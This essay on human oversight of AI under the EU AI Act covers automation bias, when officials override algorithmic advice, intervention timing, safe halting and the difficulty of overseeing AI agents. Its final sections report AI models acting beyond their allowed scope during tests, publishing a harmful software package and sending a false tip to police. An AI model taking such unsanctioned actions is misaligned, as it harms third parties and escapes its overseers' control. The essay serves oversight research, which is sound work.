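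An explanation can also hide an error by leaving something out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning containing various planted flaws, and omissions were the hardest to detect. Participants who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in people's sensitivity or readiness to follow advice across 16 sets of conditions in which the AI explained its judgement, covering more than 50,000 decisions. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with the advice alone.

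Explaining how a system works in general may do more to reveal a fault in all its outputs. Walter (2023) describes an experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which more participants identified an algorithm's bias after receiving a simple explanation of the algorithm. If a caseworker knows that the system penalises people who have often moved home, she can look for that penalty, but she could hardly infer it from one claimant's file.

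An overseer of a language model may not see the reasoning that produced an answer. Palod and colleagues point out that leading developers show users a summary of that reasoning. Even the full text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Sharing the system's error

The cases that an AI system gets wrong are often hard for people too, and people can make the same mistake without having seen the system's output. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the AI was wrong and one person, judging alone, was right. A second person, also judging alone, chose the correct answer only 47% of the time. These errors were not automation bias, because the second person had not seen the AI's output.

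More time or attention may not help with such errors. A caseworker who believes that July is a typical month for gardeners can study the file all afternoon and still agree with the system. She needs another source, perhaps a colleague who has worked with seasonal workers or a call to the claimant.

Overseers can share a system's preferences as well as its factual mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose from 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had done an arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant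 had performed.

One group chose without AI, another had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" system that took both into account. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, including the points added for being a man and deducted for being a woman.

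Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Those who chose without AI somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair system did not show this preference, and those who used the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. People who had both a warning and the relevant information still let a discriminatory system influence their choices.

The researchers do not call this automation bias, because participants deferred little to the AI. Even when it graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They tended to depart from the fair system when they preferred someone else, and to follow the generic one when it shared their preferences. Before the task, 51% had said they preferred male applicants and 60% German ones. Someone with such a preference may not see it as a fault when the system shares it, and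 so may see no reason to override the system.

Some participants may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it, which would be a failure of reactivity. Most participants would have earned more by following either system every time, and some of those interviewed afterwards put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The experiment measured choices, so its results don't distinguish participants who accepted the discrimination from those who saw nothing wrong.

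### Warnings and training

Point (b) of Article 14(4) relies on overseers being aware of automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives little reason to think a warning would help much. Participants knew that one system could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as often as the fair one. Their warning was about a fault in the system, whereas point (b) concerns a tendency in the overseers themselves. Awareness of that tendency may be even harder to act on, since overseers would still not know what to look for.

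*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

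Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. Because half of the recommendations in the second group were still sound, the flawed ones probably did more damage than the averages suggest. The training was therefore not enough to protect the doctors from flawed recommendations. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because the trial had no comparison group without it.

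More specific training may work better. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for kinds of question that a language model often got wrong and taught people about them. The training helped people anticipate when the model was likely to fail, but it did not show a similar benefit for the combined accuracy of people and model. An overseer who knows that a type of output is risky knows where to look, but she must still work out whether a particular output is wrong. A caseworker who has learned that the system often miscounts pensions can check every pension if the file lists them separately.

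Some measures make people more cautious about an AI system's answers without making them better at telling which are wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises studies in which interventions, such as making people think before they accept an answer, reduced over-reliance on AI but did not improve appropriate reliance. In signal detection terms, people's threshold for accepting an answer seems to have risen. An agency that tests its training only by counting the errors caseworkers catch would mistake this change for better judgement, so it also needs to count the correct decisions they reject.

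None of these experiments compares people who were warned about automation bias with people who were not, so they leave open whether the awareness that Article 14 requires has some small benefit. But they give good reason to doubt that awareness would be enough without time to check the system's output and something to check it against.

### What people had when they caught errors

Experience helped people notice AI errors in several experiments. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, all the radiologists had the same power to reject the AI's suggestions, but when a suggestion was wrong, the very experienced ones rated the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. The difference was sharper in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans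 where the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time in both conditions.

Under an override rule, a novice and an expert have the same power but not the same receptivity, so it matters that Article 26 requires overseers to be competent. But even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong, so competence in the underlying task does not guarantee receptivity.

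An overseer who has already formed her own opinion can also compare the output with it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays before they saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) first estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw the AI's estimate. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%.

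Seven percent is a small share, but the pathologists switched to agree with the AI only 67 times in all. The AI was wrong in 38 of those cases and right in 29, so switching led them into error more often than it corrected them. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

Attitudes to AI also matter. Participants in the emissions experiment had answered questions about AI a week before their task. Beck and colleagues found that these answers predicted performance better than demographic factors did, and that sceptics detected errors more reliably. The sceptics were also more accurate overall, which suggests that they weren't just rejecting suggestions indiscriminately. They may have checked the tables more often.

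*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point followed incorrect AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The cadets may have been better at recognising bad advice, or less willing to change their answers whatever the advice was.

An overseer's most dependable advantage is probably knowing more than the system. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which compared people and AI working together with the better of the two alone. The combination did worse when the AI was better at the task and showed gains when it was not. If this pattern holds, overseers will find it harder to contribute as systems improve, unless they have information that the system lacks, such as what the caseworker can learn by telephoning the claimant.

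Errors were also far more common in most of these experiments than in a system that works well. The AI was wrong about 28 of the 60 cases that the NHS readers saw, and in about half of its answers in the study by Palod and colleagues. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that accurate computer aids reduce this effect in mammography, but that readers miss more cancers when the aids are wrong. A caseworker whose system makes ten errors in 10,000 decisions may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors than these participants did, even if she is just as good at reading files.

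## Deciding to override

An overseer who notices that an output is wrong must still act on what she has noticed. Suppose the caseworker opens a file late on Friday, sees that the system has counted a pension twice, and thinks of the form she must fill in to reverse the decision. If she clicks "confirm", she has shown receptivity, because she recognised the reason to override, but not reactivity, because she did not act on it.

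Records from real offices show what a system advised and what an official did, but not what the official noticed. Researchers have therefore looked for situations that separate the system's advice from the official's own information about the case, such as a fault that made a tool display wrong scores, or a law that gave judges new advice but no new information about defendants.

Most of this research comes from American courts and child-welfare agencies, where officials use fairly simple statistical scores. The officials make the decision themselves, so in Baum and Laux's terms they are gates rather than switches. But like any overseer, they choose whether to follow the system.

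The judges and screeners in these studies also have to predict what people will do, which may affect how readily they defer. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that researchers have found automation bias mainly in diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover. In predictive tasks, researchers have more often found algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. The caseworker's task is mostly diagnostic, since she checks whether a claimant's income is above a limit, so she may defer more than the judges and screeners did.

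### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers also hear the call and can look up the family's administrative records. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will end up in care, it labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wants to close the report needs a supervisor's approval.

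Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had given the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the real values. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with those the tool should have shown, and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

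The workers could have agreed with wrong scores less often than with right ones without realising that any score was wrong. Someone who ignored the scores and judged every report on its merits would show the same pattern. But the workers' decisions had changed when the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it altogether. Whether or not they noticed the errors, what they heard in the call or read in the records affected what they did, as guidance control requires.

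A "correct" score in this study is the one the tool would have displayed without the fault, and that score could also be wrong about the child. So although the workers resisted a malfunction, the study does not show that they could correct the tool's ordinary errors.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied how the workers' discretion affected racial disparities in the same county. After the county sent the researchers better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations for 35,697 children in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. They compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone if every child it labelled high-risk had been investigated.

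| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers must have departed from the tool's label for at least 17.7% of Black children and 6.9% of white children, because their investigation rates differ by that much from the rates the labels would have produced. Their discretion kept the racial gap far smaller than the tool alone would have made it, but the gap was almost the same before they had the tool. So the figures don't show that workers picked out the particular Black children whose risk the tool had overestimated. They may have kept investigating roughly the same share of each group as before.

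It is also unclear whether the workers' decisions were more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was more accurate by 4.5 percentage points, but with the corrected data the workers were ahead by 2 points. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also point out that the workers don't define a correct prediction by the tool's targets, so scoring them on those targets doesn't show how well they did what they were trying to do.

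A tool can also reduce disparities caused by the people using it. In a field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025) found that access to an algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. One suggested explanation is that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Workers with the same biases might have done more harm by overriding the algorithm more often.

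### Judges who had reason to fear blame

In Kentucky, judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant must post money to leave jail. A court employee describes the case by telephone, and the judge decides within minutes. By early 2011, the employee could also give the judge a checklist rating (low, moderate or high) of the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money from anyone with a low or moderate rating. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

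In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied the recommendation's effect using about 131,000 cases. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. The law also required judges to consider the ratings, which they had previously used in about 80% of cases, and this may explain part of the rise. After adjusting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

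Judges still required money in about half of the cases where the law advised against it. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had none of the checklist's risk factors, even though judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk and the recommendation gave them no new information about the danger. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge who followed it could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime.

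In Albright's model, a judge requires money when *p* × *m* is greater than *q* × *d*:

- *p* is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released without money bail.
- *m* is the cost to the judge's reputation if that happens.
- *q* is the chance that requiring money will keep the defendant in jail.
- *d* is the cost to the judge of having kept the defendant in jail.

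Suppose *p* is 10%, *q* is 50%, *d* is 1 and *m* is 8. The judge requires money bail, because 0.8 is greater than 0.5. If the recommendation halves *m* to 4, the left side falls to 0.4, below 0.5, and the judge releases the defendant. The recommendation has changed only the judge's exposure to blame, not the risk.

If this explanation is right, some judges had recognised a good reason for leniency before 2011 but had not acted on it, which would be a failure of reactivity. But the evidence also allows an explanation more flattering to the judges. They may have thought money bail was appropriate for low-risk defendants until the legislature told them otherwise, and then followed the law because they accepted its authority.

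For *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) interviewed judges in Virginia, many of whom said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. The state had introduced a risk score for sex offenders that could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range. Sentences for rape nevertheless became about 24% shorter, and the chance of incarceration fell by five percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac think the most likely explanation is that a low score gave judges a second opinion to cite if something went wrong.

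Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before facing re-election, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote. The rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again hardly changed, so the extra deference did not make decisions noticeably better. It is hard to believe that the judges had better reasons to agree with the algorithm in those weeks than afterwards.

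In Kentucky, the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, but the caseworker's system recommends stopping payments, so she has to override it to be lenient. If she wrongly stops a payment, she can say that she followed the system, but if she keeps one going and the claimant turns out to have lied, there will be a record that she overruled a warning. Albright mentions that after someone released on low bail in Milwaukee committed a killing, a prosecutor there faced calls for removal, partly because the low bail had gone against a risk assessment.

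### Departures for reasons the system ignores

An official may also depart from a system's advice because she has a goal the system was not built to achieve. Virginia introduced another score in 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud. It was meant to identify the quarter least likely to reoffend, so that judges could give them an alternative to jail or prison. Judges followed the recommendation in 44% of the cases where the score produced one.

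The score influenced judges. Offenders who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending. Judges appeared to use it less over time.

Age explains part of this result. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult added nine. Youth counted as a sign of danger in the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they regard young people as less culpable. If judges had followed the recommendations completely, the chance of incarceration for offenders under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but it rose by four.

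Not all these departures were errors. A judge who spares a 20-year-old because of his immaturity has a reason, even if the younger man is more likely to reoffend than a man of 40. In the later, published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges' discretion improved the results therefore depends partly on how much weight sentencing should give to youth.

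Some of the departures that the records attribute to judges may have been prosecutors' decisions. Most convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence before the judge approved it.

A caseworker can have similar reasons to override her system. She might continue a claimant's payment despite a missed deadline because stopping it would leave a child without food. If the law gives her no discretion over deadlines, her agency will record her decision as an error, but she has hardly failed to respond to reasons.

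### Overrides that made decisions worse

Bail decisions in one large city in the mid-Atlantic United States offer a clearer test, because the law there gave judges the single aim of releasing most defendants while minimising misconduct. Misconduct meant missing court or being arrested again before the case ended. An algorithm recommended whether to release or detain each defendant, and judges could override it for any reason.

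In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 of these cases, decided by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain, so they did not follow the algorithm automatically.

To find out whether these overrides reflected better judgement or just a preference for releasing more or fewer people, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

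Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the pattern across stricter and more lenient judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below that score had been released.

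They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, so the judges do not seem to have been trying to prevent one at the expense of the other.

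The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates would not have identified them. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

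The worse judges also detained more low-risk people after a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, but misconduct rates did not detectably improve. They gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses and too little to risk factors that did predict misconduct. The two groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

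These judges were active enough but lacked receptivity, because they often mistook irrelevant facts for reasons to override. That does not make them less responsible. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant because of yesterday's news has changed the outcome by her own decision, and is easier to hold responsible than one who approves a bad recommendation without reading it.

Selective overriding can also bring back biases that an agency hoped the system would remove. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score for nonviolent offenders increased racial disparities statewide. But disparities did grow in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants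 with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

An individual override of this kind may look like proper attention to someone's circumstances. Green notes that frontline officials face conflicting demands to treat people consistently and to respond to individual cases. An agency has to compare many decisions to tell whether a caseworker makes exceptions for people in difficulty or for people who resemble her.

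Broader research on people working with AI also gives little support to the idea that adding a human improves decisions. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues report gains in tasks that involved creating something, but losses in those that involved making a decision, which is what overseers do.

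This comparison is demanding because a person with AI could do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. The average also does not show whether people rejected too many correct outputs, as most of the bail judges did, or accepted too many errors.

### What makes overriding costly

Organisations often make it easier to agree with a system than to depart from it. A caseworker may be able to confirm a decision with one click but have to write an explanation if she reverses it. Virginia's sentencing rules, for example, required judges to give written reasons for sentences outside the recommended range, but not for those within it.

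Judges did not have to write anything whether or not they followed the recommendation to spare low-risk offenders from jail, because it widened the range of acceptable sentences. They followed it in only 44% of cases, but complied with the sentencing ranges in about 80%. The need to justify departures from the ranges may explain some of the difference, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because a judge can comply with a range in many ways and with a recommendation in only one.

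Targets can add to the pressure. Virginia's legislature reappoints judges every eight years, and since 2009 it has formally considered their compliance with the guidelines. A judge with good reasons for many departures might still worry about how the total will look. A welfare agency would create the same worry if it ranked its caseworkers by how often they disagreed with the system.

Limited authority may also discourage overriding. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the officers who prepared reports for the bail judges could recommend departing from the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, while the judges, who needed no permission, departed in 18%. Nearly all of the officers' recommendations were to detain someone the algorithm would have released, which would also fit a fear of being blamed for a release.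 But the Allegheny screeners resisted wrong scores even when they needed approval, so an approval rule does not always stop people from acting on what they know, though it may have stopped some of the screeners.

The effect of workload is harder to assess from these studies. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely more on a system. But the bail judges usually made up their minds from a short report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and they overrode often. Haste may therefore lead to careless overrides as well as careless approvals. A caseworker with a long queue is more likely to approve, because overriding takes longer.

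None of these studies changed only the paperwork, the targets or the need for approval. They give good reason to think such burdens matter, but they don't show how many more errors people would correct if an agency removed them.

### Agreement and unresponsiveness

The clerks in the Polish job centres almost never changed the profile that the algorithm assigned. This low override rate alone does not show that they were unresponsive overseers, because it does not show whether they checked the profiles. But the mechanism confused them, which makes careful checking less likely.

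How people reach their decisions can reveal more than how often they agree with the system. Journalists have reported that doctors working for health insurers signed off on claim denials in bulk. A doctor who signs a batch without opening the files is not responding to anything in them, even if every denial is correct. The same is true of a caseworker who confirms fifty decisions at once.

The studies of judges and screeners support different conclusions about the people involved:

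| Setting | Decisions studied | Departures from the advice | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny screening, faulty scores | Hotline reports after August 2016 | More frequent when the score was wrong | Screeners responded to reasons in the case |
| Allegheny screening, racial gap | 35,697 children | At least 17.7% for Black children and 6.9% for white children | Screeners limited the tool's disparity, perhaps by keeping to their earlier practice |
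| Kentucky bail | About 131,000 cases | About half of the recommendations against money bail | Blame probably affected decisions, though respect for the law could explain part of the change |
| Virginia sentencing, nonviolent offenders | Felony sentences across the state | 56% of recommendations for an alternative to jail or prison | Judges had other aims, including leniency towards the young |
| Mid-Atlantic bail | 37,855 cases | 18% of recommendations | Most judges acted readily, but on poor reasons |

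The judges who deferred before elections are the strongest evidence here that officials sometimes base decisions on something other than the case. Even so, they probably had guidance control of those decisions. A judge who acts from fear of losing office is still deciding for a reason, though a bad one for keeping someone in jail. Fischer and Ravizza require very little reactivity to reasons, and these judges had departed from the algorithm at other times. On that account, fear of blame explains why the judges deferred but does not excuse them.

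A caseworker is in a similar position if she sees an error but confirms it because she fears her manager. If she is able to act against her fear, she can be responsible for her decision, although the agency that employs her may share the blame because it made the right choice so hard.

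## Whether the intervention changes the outcome

An overseer can notice an error, decide to correct it and act, yet fail to prevent the harm. If the harm would have happened whatever she did, the result was not sensitive to her intervention. In Fischer's Sloth and Shark cases, John never tried to save the child, but an overseer can try and fail for similar reasons, most obviously because she acts too late.

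### The time condition

An intervention can prevent harm only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ < *T*

- *t*₁ is the time from the error until the overseer notices it.
- *t*₂ is the time she then takes to decide what to do.
- *t*₃ is the time until her intervention begins to take effect.
- *T* is the time from the error until the harm can no longer be prevented or undone.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, similarly divide a control process into sensing, decision-making and intervention. They point out that a correct decision can fail simply because it takes effect too late. For example, a doctor may rightly choose antibiotics, but the infection spreads while the patient waits for the drug.

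The figures below are invented, but they show how much the condition varies between systems.

| Error | Notice | Decide | Act | Time available | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car does not brake for an obstacle | 1.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second | 4 seconds | Yes, by half a second |
| A system wrongly stops a benefit | 3 working days | 10 minutes | Overnight | 5 working days | Yes |
| A software agent emails a claimant's file to a stranger | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute | None | No |

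The car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, towards a stationary obstacle 180 metres away. It needs 60 metres to stop, so the driver has 120 metres, or four seconds, in which to start braking. If he starts after 3.5 seconds, the car stops 15 metres short. If he starts after 4.6 seconds, it hits the obstacle at about 59 km/h instead of 108, so an intervention that comes too late to prevent harm can still reduce it.

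The caseworker has days instead of seconds, but her *T* depends on which harm we mean. If she reverses the decision after the payment date, the agency can still make up the lost income by paying the arrears, but this won't get the claimant's flat back if he has already been evicted.

For most of her three days for noticing, the file is waiting in a queue. Suppose she can check 60 files a day carefully, and the system stops 100 payments a day. The backlog grows by 40 files a day, and from the middle of the second week each new file waits more than five working days before she opens it. She reads as fast as before, but every reversal now comes after the payment date. Chin and colleagues describe the same problem in a company that can answer any one complaint but not a thousand at once.

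The email cannot be recalled, so *T* is zero. A person who sees messages only after they are sent cannot meet the condition, however quickly they read.

An overseer whose intervention could not change the outcome is not always excused. If a driver could have braked within three seconds but took five because he was reading a newspaper, the outcome still depended on what he did in the first three. The passenger in Porter's example has a much better excuse, because her car prompted her to take over when it was too late.

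### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured intervention times most often in automated driving, where the car prompts the driver to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people in a driving simulator resume control when prompted, with no danger that required them to hurry. They took a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road (range about 2 to almost 26) and about 6 seconds when they had been reading a newspaper (range about 3 to 21).

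*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), an analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers take over faster in an emergency and more slowly when they are holding a phone or tablet. Studies with longer average take-over times also tended to have a wider spread, so conditions that slow the typical driver delay the slowest drivers even more.

The spread matters more than the average because slow takeovers cause the crashes. If a car gave people exactly the median time, half of them would need longer. Some drivers can be too slow even when the average is well inside the limit. Suppose a car allows 8 seconds. With one alert design, 90 drivers in 100 take over in 3 seconds and the other ten take 13, for an average of 4 seconds. With another design, everyone takes 6 seconds. The first design has the better average, but one driver in ten takes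 over too late, and none do with the second.

A manufacturer therefore needs data on the slowest drivers to know what share of people exceed the limit. A simulator study of twenty-six people can show that the range is wide, but not whether one driver in a thousand would need half a minute. For comparison, Chin and colleagues recount that the automated Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

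Average review times in an office mislead in the same way. If the agency reports that caseworkers correct errors within two days on average, they may have corrected many files the same afternoon and a few only after a month, by which time the people affected may have lost their homes.

### Halting in a safe state

Article 14(4)(e) requires that the overseer be able to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". A button that cut an automated car's power in the fast lane would interrupt the system but leave the passengers stranded in traffic. A safer procedure would slow the car, steer it to the hard shoulder and then stop it. This takes longer, so a safe stop can increase *t*₃ and make the time condition harder to meet.

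Stopping a system can also do harm even when it controls no moving machinery. Suppose the caseworker finds that a faulty update has begun to cancel pensions and presses the stop button. If the payment system sends money only when it receives an instruction, the halt may leave every pensioner in the city unpaid that month, including those whose files were correct. If the system repeats last month's payments when it receives no new instructions, the halt protects nearly all of them, though some people will be overpaid. Whether she should press the button therefore depends on what the payment system does by default afterwards.

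A system may also be partway through a task when someone tries to stop it. If it has deleted a claimant's old bank details and not yet entered the new ones, it needs to finish the change or restore the old details before halting. The provider therefore has to decide in advance which states are safe to stop in, and these may differ between the day before payments go out and the day after.

Effective intervention is harder for systems that act in many different settings. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that an emergency shutdown triggered by certain events works only if someone can specify those events beforehand, and that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state. The first requirement applies mainly to automatic shutdowns, because a person with a stop button can react to something nobody foresaw, provided she notices it. A rollback needs a safe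 state whether a person or an automatic trigger starts it.

Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as requiring providers to design for oversight and tell deployers what measures to take, but not as clearly requiring deployers to carry those measures out. A benefits system could then have a well-designed stop procedure but nobody at the agency on duty to use it.

### Stopping a process and undoing its effects

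A stop prevents further actions but leaves earlier ones in place. If the faulty update cancelled 200 pensions before the caseworker pressed the button, those people have no pension until someone restores it. Article 14 covers reversals separately from stops, but it does not guarantee that a reversal will undo the effects the output has already had.

Removing a harmful software package from a public registry, where programmers download code, prevents new downloads but does not affect copies people already have. During a test in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published such a package on a public registry. According to Fortune (2026), the package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

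Some reversals also don't last. Suppose the caseworker restores a payment on Monday because the system counted the claimant's pension twice. She doesn't correct the duplicate entry in the records, so when the system recalculates every claim that night, it stops the payment again. In another office, a caseworker's manager reviews the week's reversals on Friday and cancels those he dislikes. In either case, the caseworker may not learn that her reversal was undone unless the claimant rings again. The agency's log still shows a reversal, so counting reversals would overestimate caseworkers' influence on what claimants receive.

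Even a lasting reversal may not undo what others have done in reliance on the original decision. By the time the caseworker restores the benefit, the system may have sent the housing office a notice that the claimant no longer qualifies, and the office may have begun to act on it. The caseworker has authority only within her own agency, so she can ask the housing office to reconsider but cannot reverse what it has done.

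### Why agents are harder to oversee

All of these difficulties are worse with AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with limited human involvement, using tools such as email, databases and payment services. The AI Act does not define "AI agent". Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, so Article 14 will apply only to some. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but one that answers customers' questions and issues refunds generally is not, unless it feeds into decisions about, for example, credit.

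An agent may take many actions while its overseer is considering one. If it acts every two seconds and she needs five minutes to notice a mistake, understand it and stop the agent, it takes another 150 actions before it stops. Some of them will probably depend on the mistake. If the agent recorded the wrong income for a claimant and then used it to set his rent subsidy, notify his landlord and schedule a repayment, correcting the income leaves those later actions in place, and the overseer has to find out which ones relied on it.

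Small error rates also add up over a long series of actions. If each action has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 200 actions is about 63%. An overseer who checks only the final result might miss an early error whose effects have already spread outside the organisation.

Those effects often fall on people who have nothing to do with the agent or its user. Nannini and colleagues give the examples of someone who receives an email without knowing that an agent wrote it and someone whose account changes because an agent called another company's software. They may be the first to notice a problem, but they may not know whom to tell. The overseer has no power over another company's records.

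Nannini and colleagues list actions that cannot be undone: sending emails to outsiders, executing financial transactions, modifying live databases and deploying code. They argue that if this irreversibility would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, reviewing the actions afterwards is not enough, and the provider must make it possible to intervene while the agent is working. On their reading, a person does not have to approve every action, because Article 14(4) requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", and the provider's risk assessment determines which actions need approval.

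Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic than Nannini and colleagues. They think Article 14(4) naively assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that halting the agent or reversing its actions is technically feasible. The two groups agree about the difficulty and differ mainly over how far good design can overcome it. Nannini and colleagues' approach seems workable where the provider can list the dangerous kinds of action beforehand, such as payments above a certain sum, but less so where the same kind of action is trivial in one place and serious in another.

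### The false tip in Philadelphia

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 was of the second sort. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and performed them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form on the page as though it might have information about a case listed there.

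Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. It shut down the automated test and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

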